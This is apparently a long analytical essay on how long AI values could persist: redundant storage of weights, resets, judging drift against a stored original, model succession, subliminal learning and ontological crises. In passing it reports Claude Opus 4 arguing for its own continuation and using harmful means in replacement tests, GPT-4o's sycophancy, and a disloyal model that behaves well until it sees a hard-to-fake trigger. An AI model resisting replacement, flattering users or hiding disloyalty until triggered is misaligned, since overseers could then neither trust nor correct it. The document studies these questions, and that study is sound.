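Stored bits occasionally flip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. NVIDIA's specification page *moonshotai kimi k2 instruct* lists a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with a trillion weights. At eight bits per weight, a model of that size takes up 8 trillion bits, or one terabyte. If each bit independently had a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between one check and the next, a single copy would collect about 8 million wrong bits between checks, and nobody could tell from that copy alone which bits were wrong.

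With three copies, a computer can compare them bit by bit and take a majority vote. If two copies have a 1 and the third has a 0, the computer changes the 0 to a 1. The result is wrong only if the same bit has flipped in two copies. There are three possible pairs, so the chance is 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three in a trillion, and about 24 of the 8 trillion bits come out wrong. With five copies, the same bit has to flip in three of them. There are ten possible sets of three, so the chance is 10 × (10⁻⁶)³ per bit, or about 0.00008 wrong bits per check. At one check a month, that is about one wrong bit in a thousand years. With seven copies, it would be about one in 300 million years.

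Real storage has an error rate lower than one in a million. *Keeping Bits Safe* (2010), by the digital preservation specialist David Rosenthal, describes a test at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, in which a program wrote large files to the laboratory's storage systems and checked them over six months. About 1.2 bytes in every billion were permanently wrong, although the systems had recorded no error. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would have about 1,200 wrong bytes after half a year.

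When a reader asked how much extra storage a billion years would need, Finnveden started from a failure rate for computer memory and assumed that the copies would be compared every day and errors corrected by majority vote. Three copies of a petabyte (a thousand terabytes) would end up with about a million errors, while five copies would have a 99.99 per cent chance of ending with none. He also calculated that if each of five sites had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on any given day, and staff replaced failed sites within a day, there would be a 99.96 per cent chance that at least one site was working at every moment of the billion years.

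Storing whole copies is the crudest way to protect information from errors. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the noisy-channel theorem from information theory, which implies that a sender can make the chance of error in a long message as small as they like by lengthening the message by a constant factor. Computers can also protect calculations by doing each part on several machines and passing on the most common answer. A calculation of *w* steps then takes about *w* log *w* steps, so going from a billion steps to a billion billion only doubles the overhead per step.

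### Failures that reach every copy

Multiplying the copies' chances of failure together is valid only if the copies fail independently, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge. They think independence is a fair assumption for small hardware faults, but a meteor that hits a computer affects all its bits at once, and no code inside that computer could recover them. This is why the copies need to be far apart. If an institution spread them across the Earth and replaced any that were damaged or destroyed, only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy them all.

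Errors at distant sites aren't always independent, however. Suppose that one error in every million damages the same bit in every copy because all the sites run the same faulty software. The last column of the table shows the result.

| Copies | Wrong bits per check, all errors independent | Wrong bits per check, one error in a million shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 million | 8 million |
| 3 | 24 | 32 |
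| 5 | 0.00008 | 8 |
| 7 | 0.0000000003 | 8 |

Even a tiny share of common errors makes the result for five copies 100,000 times worse than a calculation that assumes independent errors suggests. Adding more copies does not help, because common errors produce a unanimous vote for the wrong answer.

In practice, copies often fail together. Baker, Shah and colleagues, in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, describe a New York data centre that the attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed. A second centre across the river took over at first, but staff couldn't reach it because of the chaos in the streets, and eventually it could not keep running unattended. A single administrator with authority over every copy can also wipe them all by mistake. Even data that survives intact is useless if nobody has kept the decryption key or a program that can read the format. Baker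 and colleagues conclude that extra copies don't help much unless they are also more independent, in who runs them as well as where they are.

They also recommend finding hidden damage quickly. If errors arrive at a steady rate, checking twice as often halves the chance that a bit flips between checks. With five copies, the expected damage per check then falls to an eighth, and the expected damage per year falls to a quarter.

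Rosenthal raised the same worry on DSHR's Blog, in *Correlated Failures* (2021), with the examples of ransomware and coronal mass ejections, eruptions from the Sun that can damage electronics over a wide area. Losing every copy is permanent, however many there were. If an event that destroyed them all were equally likely every year, its yearly probability would have to be below about one in 1.4 million for the values to have an even chance of lasting a million years. Records of wars and computer viruses don't go back far enough to establish a figure like that.

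No one could test the storage itself either. In *Keeping Bits Safe*, Rosenthal calculates that for a petabyte to have a 50 per cent chance of surviving a century undamaged, the average bit would need a half-life about 60 million times the age of the universe, even if random flips were the only danger. To check that a system was that good, a buyer could fill a thousand of them, wait a year and look for about five flipped bits, but the test would cost ten times as much as the system and still prove little. Finnveden's figure of 99.99 per cent therefore depends on a model's assumptions.

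Rosenthal's pessimism is partly about money, though, and a model's weights are small by an archive's standards. He puts the cost of keeping a petabyte online in 2008 at about a million dollars a year. At that rate, a terabyte would have cost about a thousand dollars a year, so a government could easily afford hundreds of copies, on different kinds of machine and under different administrators. Shared failures would still be possible, but much rarer than in an archive that can barely afford its second copy. According to DSHR's Blog, a widely used guide for digital archives recommends only two or three copies.

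### Moving to new machines

Computing hardware typically lasts about five years, so an institution that lasted a million years would have to move its stored minds to new hardware about 200,000 times. Baker and colleagues mention that Shang dynasty astronomers in China carved eclipse records on bones and tortoise shells. Researchers could still use those records about 3,200 years later, although nobody had maintained them for most of that time. Digital data needs power and replacement parts, and is far more vulnerable than paper to a loss of funding, so a stored mind would last no longer than the organisation looking after it.

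An exact copy of the weights may also behave differently on another computer, because language models do arithmetic with rounded numbers and different equipment can round differently. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the processors, or how many requests they handle together, can change a model's answers significantly. Models that reason at length are especially prone to this, because a tiny rounding difference near the start can change the reasoning that follows. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that commercial services don't always give the same answer to the same prompt, even with random word choice turned off.

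Engineers can fix this, but the model then runs more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of SGLang, a program for running language models, that gives repeatable output with an average slowdown of about 34 per cent, compared with 61.5 per cent for Thinking Machines Lab's earlier method. Even a hundredfold slowdown would hardly matter for a judge that is rarely used. A later computer can reproduce an earlier one's rounding exactly if someone has kept a full description of it. Otherwise a preserved judge might rule differently on new equipment, at least in close cases, even if its weights were unchanged.

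### Correct processing

According to Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, error correction guarantees that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly. Its main limit is that it does not protect against unpredictable changes that come from processing new information correctly.

If an AI system learns something and in the process comes to care a little less about one of its original aims, many of its weights change. The program makes five copies of the new weights, and at the next check all five match bit for bit. Error correction therefore detects no error, and it will preserve the altered aim as faithfully as it preserved the original.

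Designers might prevent learning from changing an AI system's values if they could keep its goals in a separate part that learning never touches. They would then only need to store that part. Human values seem instead to be a mixture of habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, spread through everything else a person knows. If AGI is similar, learning might occasionally shift its values. The proposed remedy is for institutions to trust systems that have barely changed more than those that have been learning for a long time.

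### The original as judge

A reset returns an AI system to an earlier stored state and discards what it has learned since. An institution could reset its systems as often as it liked, but a system that forgets everything each night can't run a power grid or a research laboratory. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore suggests a hierarchy in which systems that need long experience keep it, and others that engage less deeply with the work check that the experienced systems are doing nothing dangerous. For a new or serious question, the institution starts up the original system, tells it only what it needs to know, and asks for a decision.

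In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill imagines an AGI whose goal is to enforce a constitution. Other AGIs would do the enforcing and learn as they went, and the institution would reload the original AGI to check that their goal hadn't changed. He compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them about the United States Constitution, instead of leaving its interpretation to the Supreme Court.

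Restored founders could disagree about what the Constitution means, as Madison and Hamilton did in 1791 over whether it allowed Congress to charter a national bank. The founders would therefore have to store a rule for settling disagreements as well. They would also need to be told what had changed since their deaths. Before ruling on police searches of mobile phones, Madison would have to learn what a telephone is, what people keep on one and what the police do with it. The longer he had been dead, the longer the briefing would be, and whoever wrote it would have a good deal of power over his ruling.

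Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose starting many copies of the original, giving each a different summary with the arguments in a different order, and letting them discuss the case. Earlier copies could also advise on how to brief later ones. A majority vote would remove most mistakes that are effectively random. If each of five copies had a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a case, and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. But the copies have identical weights, so if a misleading fact gets into all five briefings, or if the original has a blind spot, they will probably all make the same mistake. If they always made the same mistakes, the vote would be wrong 10 per cent of the time, as often as a single copy.

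The same copies could look for drift in a more experienced system. One sign would be that a fresh copy, given a fair summary of what the experienced system now wants, is confident that this would break a rule the copy never wanted broken. Another would be that the experienced system's conclusion depends on the order in which it met the arguments, if the system agrees that the order should not matter.

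Neither sign is infallible. Suppose the founders of an AI judge wanted to prevent suffering but believed that fish feel no pain. A later version reads the evidence, decides that fish do feel pain, and wants to restrict fishing. A fresh copy told only the conclusion might report drift, even though the later version has correctly applied the original value to a new fact. Finnveden and his co-authors accept that what counts as drift will depend on the goal. They say that if the copies cannot agree, a cautious institution could choose an option that is mediocre but certainly not catastrophic, and keep its systems away from whatever argument caused the disagreement.

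Testing can also miss disloyalty. An institution could put a copy through simulated crises to see whether it stayed loyal, but some inputs are hard to fake and easy to recognise. For example, nobody today can find the factors of a certain very large number, but any computer could check them. A disloyal system could behave well until it saw such factors. The suggested solutions are to supervise a system whenever such an input appears, or to read its intentions directly from its internal workings, which would require much better tools than exist now.

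Formation Research, a group that studies how to prevent lock-in, accepts the argument that an AI system's values could be stored almost perfectly, and proposes using some of the same operations to keep them from persisting. Designers could make a powerful AI system restart regularly, so that it would periodically give up control and other people would have a chance to act. They could also add random noise to its weights while it runs, or limit its lifespan, in effect reintroducing death. The group admits that noise would usually make the system worse at everything, including what people want from it. A restart would erase what the system had learned but restore its old goals, so it would help only if somebody acted before the system regained control. A regime that had planned for restarts would keep another copy running to avoid losing control.

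### Stalin's copies and self-editing

MacAskill's regime of Stalin copies uses the same technology differently. Madison's ghost gives advice, while the Stalins would hold every office and move to new hardware whenever they needed to. Resetting the copies could keep them from growing apart as they had different experiences. It would not end the rivalry between them, because that comes from the original Stalin's ambition, which each reset would restore. A copy might also object to losing its memory.

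A mind may be able to make its own values permanent. Today people can change their own preferences only clumsily, for instance by choosing different friends, meditating or taking drugs. MacAskill expects that digital people who understood their own weights well enough could edit them precisely, and that biological people might eventually be able to do something similar. A religious zealot could make himself permanently certain that his faith is true, whatever the evidence. A party loyalist could make his loyalty irrevocable to prove its depth. MacAskill thinks people who aren't extremists would make such changes too, because there could be strong social pressure to adopt an unshakeable horror of views their community found repugnant.

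If people could edit their own preferences, some edits would leave them with no wish to reverse the change. MacAskill's example is a person who makes himself want to obey a favourite religious teacher and also want to keep wanting this. He would never choose to undo the edit, however long he lived. Much would therefore depend on what people happen to believe when the tools for such edits arrive, and on which edit they make first.

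Fixing a preference does not always fix what a person does, though. A follower who has fixed his preference to obey a teacher will obey a new doctrine if the teacher changes it. Self-editing would give the most lasting results where the preference is for a particular outcome and the person has the power to bring it about. It would also preserve mistakes, because someone who worded the edit badly would no longer want to correct it.

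### Resetting minds that may matter

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that frequent resets, and some kinds of testing, would raise severe ethical problems if done to human minds. AI systems might also be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count morally. They describe how testers could hold thousands of conversations with separate copies of a human, frighten some, drug others, and leave a few in a simulated environment for years to find out what the person really wanted. An AI judge started up for one case and then switched off might live for a few hours, and there could be a very large number of such judges.

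They do not try to settle whether an institution like this would be a moral catastrophe. They reply that minds very unlike ours might not be harmed by the things that harm us, and that it may well be possible to design AGI systems for which resets are harmless. They add that they also want to know what unscrupulous people could do, and that the objection will not stop such people. But the objection could still affect which values last. If resets do harm the AI systems, a government with scruples would use fewer of them and accept more drift, which would give rulers who didn't care an advantage in stability.

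### How confident the proponents are

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most confident that a stagnant civilisation on Earth, whose AI systems would have little to learn, could stay stable for millions of years, though they give no probability for this. More generally, they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any source of internal drift it wanted to.

They are less confident that a society could stay stable for billions or trillions of years. The civilisation would have to leave the Earth, which requires technology that doesn't exist yet, and it might meet aliens. A trillion years is also more than 70 times the present age of the universe, so unpredictable physical events might disrupt the society. They think aliens are the most likely of these threats to end lock-in. Leaving aliens aside, they think a society that stays stable for a trillion years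 is probably possible, and that the case is robust enough to justify a probability of at least 20 per cent. Like their other claims, this estimate is only about feasibility.

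## The replacement of AI models by newer models

The institutions that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe would keep one original AI system for as long as they lasted. Today's AI companies replace each model every year or two with a newer one that takes over its work. This model succession is an obvious objection to the claim that AI systems need not undergo turnover, because models seem to have very short generations.

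### How long a model stays in use

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April 2026, seven weeks after GPT-5.4, according to 9to5Mac. OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT less than six months later, on 14 October, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which reprints the company's announcements. GPT-5.1 had an even shorter run. The date in its technical name is 13 November 2025, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list 11 March 2026 as the day it left ChatGPT. Conversations begun with GPT-5.1 continued automatically on GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4.

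A model that leaves ChatGPT may still be available through the API, which other companies use to run OpenAI's models in their own software. GPT-5.5 remains available there. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model in the API. Its list of planned shutdowns, which runs to April 2027, does not include GPT-5.5.

The table shows how long several models were or will be available in their makers' APIs. The retirement dates come from OpenAI's list and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. The starting dates come from the models' technical names and are usually close to the release dates.

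| Model | Date in its name | Leaves the API | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| GPT-4o (second version) | August 2024 | January 2027 (planned) | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
| o3 | April 2025 | December 2026 (planned) | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
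| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 (planned) | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 (planned) | 14 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | April 2027 (planned) | 17 |

The median lifespan of a model is 16 months. At that pace, a thousand years would contain 750 generations of models, compared with about 40 human ones. If each generation passes a value on with probability *f*, and nobody restores a lost value, humans would need an *f* of about 98.3 per cent to have an even chance of keeping the value for a thousand years. Models would need about 99.91 per cent. They may need an even higher *f*, because new versions appear much more often than old ones retire. GPT-6.2 Sol, for example, came out seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Sol, according to endoflife.date.

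Anthropic retires old models to free computers for newer ones, not because the old ones wear out. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models the company runs.

### What companies keep

In the same document, Anthropic promised to preserve, for at least as long as the company exists, the weights of every publicly released model and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on. One reason is that retiring a model is a loss to users who are attached to it and to researchers who want to compare it with newer ones. Another, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have preferences that matter morally. Anthropic also cited safety, because some Claude models behaved badly in tests where they faced replacement and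 had no acceptable way to object.

Storing a model's weights costs very little compared with running the model for the public. But a company's promise to store them lasts only as long as the company does, and few companies have lasted even two centuries. The company could also have good reason to break the promise if a model turned out to be dangerous, because someone could steal the weights.

A few old models have stayed in use or come back. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but still offers it to paying users of its chat service and, on request, through the API (Anthropic, *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*). It has not promised to do the same for other models. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back because some subscribers said they needed more time to switch and preferred the old model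 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

OpenAI has also withdrawn new versions of its models. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, and four days later it returned to the earlier version because the new one was overly agreeable. That June it reversed an update to o4-mini that was less than a week old, after its automatic monitoring detected more flagged content. These were modest resets, but no human society can do anything similar, because it cannot replace a younger generation with the previous one.

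### How values reach a successor

Some of what carries over from one model to the next is written down. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, and announced at least five revisions to it between September 2025 and October 2026. Many of the changes concern safety, such as an added section on teenagers and fuller guidance on users in distress. According to the announcement reprinted by Releasebot, the revision of 29 October 2026 reorganised the document around five values (faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care) and dropped most of the detailed advice on style.

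A written specification can pass unchanged from one model to the next and still preserve very few values. In an explanation of its Model Spec, OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal independently. The models should follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. A newer model that inherited this approach faithfully would mainly inherit a readiness to act on other people's wishes, which change as the people do.

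Training data is a less deliberate way for values to pass from one model to the next. The system card for GPT-5.5, the safety document released with it, lists public text from the internet, material from business partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate (OpenAI (2026) says the same of its other models). Most of the text available for training one model is still available for the next, so successive models will resemble each other even if nobody plans it. Much of that text is by people who have since died, so a new model also learns directly from them, while a child learns mostly from living people.

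More and more of the text used to train new models comes from people who have talked to earlier ones. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu et al., 2025) studies this feedback loop, in which models learn from people who are learning from models. "Lock-in" here has a narrower meaning than in the work of Finnveden and his co-authors: a whole population becomes entrenched in confident false beliefs. In the paper's mathematical model, lock-in has two causes, the feedback loop and people's excessive trust in the AI's claims. In its simulations, the loop reduced the variety of people's knowledge and values, and the loss was visible well before the population became locked in.

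They then looked for the same loss in WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. The conversations covered a narrower range of concepts when new versions of the models came out, which they say partially supports their hypothesis. This is weak evidence about values, because a new version may attract different users or tasks, and a person who asks about fewer topics has not necessarily adopted the model's opinions. Still, it suggests that a change of model can alter what people write, and some of that writing may end up in the training data of later models.

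Developers can also train a new model directly on an older one's output. The new model would be expected to acquire traits that show in the older model's answers, such as excessive politeness. Cloud and co-authors (2025) found that traits can pass even when the output seems unrelated to them. In their experiment, as summarised in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the researchers instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it produce something unrelated, such as continuations of lists of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes acquired the obsession, naming cats as its favourite animal and answering in cat puns.

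Cloud and co-authors attribute the effect to the student starting out as nearly the same network as the teacher. Training the student to produce the teacher's numbers changes its weights, and because the two networks began alike, those changes tend to bring the rest of its behavior closer to the teacher's too. The effect generally did not appear when teacher and student came from different base models. It appeared reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in small models from Alibaba and Google.

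How much this matters for succession depends on how developers make the new model. If they adapt it from the same base as its predecessor, hidden traits could pass between them in data that looks harmless to any human inspector. If they train it from scratch, traits probably cannot pass this way. Judging by its title, the 2026 paper narrows the conditions further by attributing the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and adding a small set of new ones. The paper concentrates on models with public weights because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so the explanation is harder to check for the GPT models on which the effect was most reliable.

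Mannheim thought that elders pass on most of their attitudes without noticing, and the number lists are a strange machine version of this. But a developer who suspects such a transfer can check for it, because the company has the training data and the teacher and student models, and can repeat the training without the suspicious part.

Finally, people at the company decide which of the old model's habits to keep. OpenAI's notes on its GPT-5 series are mostly about conversational style. An update in January 2026 made the default personality more conversational, one in February made answers "more measured and grounded in tone", and one in March reduced overly declarative phrasing. Some of these decisions follow customer complaints, so users influence what successors are like. Traits that many people pay for, as they did for GPT-4o's, are more likely to survive than traits few people would miss.

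### Differences between versions

A model's tone can change without its values changing, and developers' descriptions are a poor way to tell the two apart. Anthropic writes that each Claude model has a unique character, and describes Opus 3 as playful and inclined to philosophical monologues. Flattery is closer to a matter of values, since a model that tells people what they want to hear is less honest. OpenAI removed an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o in April 2025 and was still reducing flattery in GPT-6 in October 2026, so the problem had either persisted through several changes of model or kept coming back.

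Researchers could measure this better by asking every version in a model family the same moral and political questions, as the General Social Survey has done with Americans since 1972. Survey researchers cannot fully separate the effects of age, period and cohort, but models would be easier to study in this respect because a stored model does not age. Researchers could ask a 2024 model and a 2026 model the same questions on the same day, and repeat each question a thousand times. They would still have to vary the wording, because a model's answer can depend on it.

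Retiring AI models makes it harder to compare them with newer ones. Anthropic says one drawback of retirement is that researchers lose access to old models for comparative studies. Once a model leaves the API, normally only its developer can run the comparison, and the developer has an interest in the result.

### Succession compared with human turnover

The table compares the two kinds of replacement.

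| | Human turnover | Model succession |
|---|---|---|
| Who arrives | Many different children every year | One new model, in as many identical copies as customers need |
| Who leaves | Mostly the oldest people, by dying | Whichever versions the company stops running |
| Who chooses the newcomer's values | Nobody entirely, though parents, schools and friends all have some influence | The company, as far as its methods allow |
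| Can the old version return? | No | Yes, while somebody has the weights and will pay to run them |
| Time to replace most of the population | Several decades | A year or two |

A human cohort's share of the population rises and falls over a lifetime, but a company can move all the users of one AI model version to the next in a day. Any difference in values between the two versions then immediately affects the average across AI models in use.

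Members of a human cohort also change their minds at least a little, but a released model mostly doesn't, because its weights stay fixed until the company updates them. Instructions and stored notes about a user can change how the model behaves, but those changes don't carry over to the next user. Current models therefore fit the settled-dispositions view more closely than any person does, and nearly all the change in their values comes from replacement.

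That makes turnover more important for today's AI than for people, which seems to count against AI values lasting. However, human turnover happens whether or not anyone wants it, whereas a company decides each time whether to replace a model. If the company stopped replacing its models, nearly all the change in their values would stop too. People's values would still change if people stopped dying, because they would still change their minds.

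The row on newcomers' values shows another difference. Children grow up among many influences that their parents do not control, whereas one organisation trains a new model to a specification it wrote. Models could then replace one another every few months for centuries without any drift in values, if the organisation wanted the same thing each time and was able to get it. If it changed its mind, the next model would reflect this within months. Much of the change in AI values may therefore come from changes in who runs AI companies or in what those people want.

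### Designed successors

MacAskill relies on this control over newcomers when he argues, in the Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, that values could pass perfectly to designed beings. He thinks the population of a future dictatorship would more likely endorse its ruler, having been designed to do so, than secretly hate the regime, as people tend to imagine. A ruler who was certain that nobody would rebel would not need to watch anyone.

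He also thinks that this could happen without a dictator. He asks whether moral progress might depend on new generations replacing old ones, as Planck thought scientific progress does. If so, it needs newcomers whose makers have not decided too much of their morality in advance. A society that gave all its AI systems the moral norms of the day, even for decent reasons, might lose that source of improvement. The worry applies to today's AI companies as much as to future tyrants, since each company tries to give its next model the values it now considers good.

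Present methods of passing values from one model to the next are far from perfect. OpenAI did not intend GPT-4o to be overly agreeable, and Anthropic did not intend to build a model that resisted replacement. If a developer cannot always get the behaviour it asks for, or notice traits that pass between models through lists of numbers, small errors could build up over many generations. But a developer that keeps the weights of old models can compare the newest model with the first one, so it need not rely only on the model just before it.

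How long values last depends on whether transmission from one model to the next improves. Suppose a value has a 5 per cent chance of being lost at the first succession. If the chance stays at 5 per cent, about 2 per cent of such values will survive 75 successions, which is a century at the present pace. If the chance halves at each succession because the tools for checking keep improving, about 90 per cent will survive no matter how many successions follow. MacAskill makes a similar argument about political power, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to secure itself for the next twenty, and those twenty years to prepare for the following forty.

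The replacement of AI models might also end. MacAskill argues that upheavals from new technology would become rarer as society approached technological maturity, a hypothetical point at which all major technologies have been invented, and would then stop. He is writing about societies, but his argument seems to cover AI models too. Companies replace models mainly because newer ones are more capable. Once nobody could build a more capable one, the only reasons left to replace a model would be to change its character or correct a mistake.

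The values that became permanent in this way would belong to the last generation of models, which might have little in common with the first. If models kept being replaced for a century before maturity, and a value had a 99 per cent chance of being passed on each time, a value held by today's models would have about a 47 per cent chance of surviving to maturity. At 99.9 per cent, it would have a 93 per cent chance. Nobody knows how far away maturity is, or whether such a point exists.

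### If models help to make their successors

So far, people have chosen what new models are like. That could change if models do more of the research that produces their successors, though not all of that research shapes values. A model that finds a faster way to train passes on none of its character, but one that writes training examples, grades a successor's answers or designs its tests might well pass some on.

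Some evidence suggests that a model could do this on purpose. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially when its successor would not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means such as persuasion, but resorted to harmful ones when the test left it no others. Anthropic says it tries to train models to react more calmly to such situations.

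Anthropic has also started to ask retiring models what they want future models to be like. It records the answers but does not promise to act on them. In its interview, Opus 3 answered that it hoped its "spark" would endure in some form in later models. Such an answer may show only what a model has learned to say about retirement, and Anthropic partly concedes this when it warns that the context can bias the replies. But a model with the same preference that helped train its successor could act on that preference without being asked.

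Influence can last without being deliberate if it runs in both directions. Suppose the people at a company score 80 on some scale of values and their current model scores 20. With each new model, they close part of the gap by bringing the model's values nearer to their own. Meanwhile they use the models every day, and their own views move 5 per cent of the way towards the model's. The table shows where the two eventually meet.

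| Share of the gap people close with each new model | Where people and models meet |
|---|---|
| 50% | 74.5 |
| 10% | 60 |
| 5% | 50 |
| 1% | 30 |

If people's views stayed fixed, the models would always end at 80, however slowly the company corrected them. When people's views and the models' values both change, the first model permanently shifts the values of everyone after it, and the shift is larger when people correct the models less. In the last row, people end up 50 points from where they began, without having decided to change.

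The example's numbers are invented, and it leaves out that people argue with one another, read old books and sometimes dislike what a chatbot tells them. It isolates the rate of correction, which could fall as models take over more of the research. A company could estimate that rate by testing each new model against the specification and against stored earlier models, as long as the people running the tests don't leave the scoring to the models.

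## Changes in values through learning and reflection

An AI system could end up with different values even if nobody ever replaced it, because it would have to keep learning. People's convictions can also change during their lifetimes, though the American panel surveys found little lasting change over four years.

### Why people's goals change

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman name four things in *AGI and Lock-in* that typically change what people want. One is their physical condition, such as starvation. Another is age, which shifts values in partly predictable ways. People also give in to social pressure, and they change their minds when they learn something or consider a new argument.

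One explanation for why people's values change is evolutionary. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but people don't aim to have as many as possible. They want things that used to lead to descendants, such as food and status, and the most useful wants differ between hungry and well-fed people, or children and grandparents. An AI system has no such history. If its designers understood how training forms goals, they could leave out hunger, ageing and the wish to fit in. A system that aimed directly at what its trainers rewarded would also have little to gain from changing its aim.

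Designers are a long way from that understanding, as the overly agreeable version of GPT-4o showed. A model that tells people what they want to hear is at least close to one that yields to social pressure. Even perfect designers would have to let their systems learn, since a system that runs a port, for example, has to find out which ships are coming and what to do when a crane breaks.

### Goals kept apart and goals spread out

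Learning is less likely to change a goal that is stored separately from the rest of a system, as a thermostat's target temperature is, than one spread throughout it, as human values seem to be. A nurse's kindness consists of what she notices, which patients she remembers and what she would be ashamed to do. A bad year on the ward could change all of these without her ever deciding to be less kind.

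In a passage quoted on Reducing Suffering, Robin Hanson suggests it may be possible to build AI systems whose values are kept in small modules, stored in several copies and insulated from the rest of the system. But he expects this separation to get harder as systems grow, because many parts of a complex system influence what it does in any situation. Today's language models don't store their values separately, and a model's honesty depends on the same weights as its grammar.

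Since a released model's weights stay fixed, a shift in its aims during a long job usually comes from the text it has accumulated, and deleting that text undoes the shift. A system that learned by changing its own weights would be harder to correct without discarding what it had learned.

### Goals that refer to things that don't exist

An AI system may learn that its goal refers to something that doesn't exist, even if the goal itself never changes. Suppose that doctors in 1800 had built an AI system and told it to protect everything that has vital force, the power that many people then believed separated living things from dead matter. The system studies chemistry and concludes that there is no vital force. Its goal is unchanged, but taken literally, the goal now gives it nothing to protect. If the system looks instead for the nearest thing that does exist, it finds several candidates,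 which would lead it to protect different things.

| | Uses energy to maintain itself | Can reproduce | Can feel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak tree | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Mule | Yes | Almost never | Yes |
| Virus | No | Yes, inside a host's cells | No |

An agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains. If the agent's goal is defined in terms of one model and it adopts a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined, and the agent must translate it into the terms of the new one before it can plan anything. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a given temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. In quantum physics atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the agent's new model may not mention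 them at all.

One way to avoid the problem is to define the agent's goal in terms of its sensor readings, which mean the same whatever theory it holds. De Blanc rejects this because builders care about what the sensors measure, such as the temperature of a room, and an agent that cared only about the reading might tamper with the thermometer.

He offers a partial solution for very small worlds. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program searches for a translation under which each model predicts, as nearly as possible, what the other predicts about the effects of moving and what the agent will see. The best result of ten runs was this:

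| Place in the five-place corridor | Counts as, in the four-place corridor |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The value of each new place is the average value of the old places it might correspond to, weighted by the probability of each match. The new right end therefore gets a value of 1 and every other place gets 0, which is what most people would expect.

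The middle of a corridor is harder to recognise than its ends. If the agent had wanted to stand at place 2, the same translation would give the new place 2 a value of 1 and the new place 3 a value of about a half, so the agent would have a preference for the new place 3 that nobody gave it. A middle place translated into the new model and back comes out as itself only about 85 per cent of the time, and after five round trips this would fall to about 57 per cent. Comparing copies bit by bit would not reveal the change, because the computer makes no mistake at any stage.

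An institution that had kept the original goal could avoid this build-up by translating it directly into the newest theory each time. But the method works by finding similarities between two models, and an original from centuries ago might have little in common with the latest one. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He adds that humans go through ontological crises too, and that researchers should find out how they handle them. Many people have stopped believing in souls but still care about each other, so some translations evidently succeed, even if nobody can describe the procedure.

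### Telling drift from a correct response to facts

Suppose the founders of an AI system that looks after a forest told it to put out every fire. After decades of study, it wants to let small fires burn, because some pines release their seeds only after a fire, and because dead wood that doesn't burn in small fires builds up and eventually feeds an enormous one. Its values may have drifted, or they may be the same and it may have learned more about forests.

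*AGI and Lock-in* also gives a plainer sign of drift than a fresh copy's objection or dependence on the order of the arguments. The system has drifted if any sensible listener would recognise that what it now wants contradicts values the original stated clearly. In the forest example, whether there is a contradiction depends on what the founders explained. If they wanted a living forest and thought of firefighting as a means to it, there is no contradiction. If they said that no tree should ever burn, there is one, and the new facts don't remove it.

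Whether a fresh copy objects depends heavily on the summary it gets. "It is going to let the forest burn" would alarm the copy, while a summary that mentioned the seeds might not. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest having other AI systems search for accurate summaries that would make the original object. This would reveal a good deal of drift, but it would also turn up the most alarming true description of every good decision. A slaveholder who came to see that slavery was wrong would probably fail the test, because his younger self would object on hearing that he planned to give away the family's fortune.

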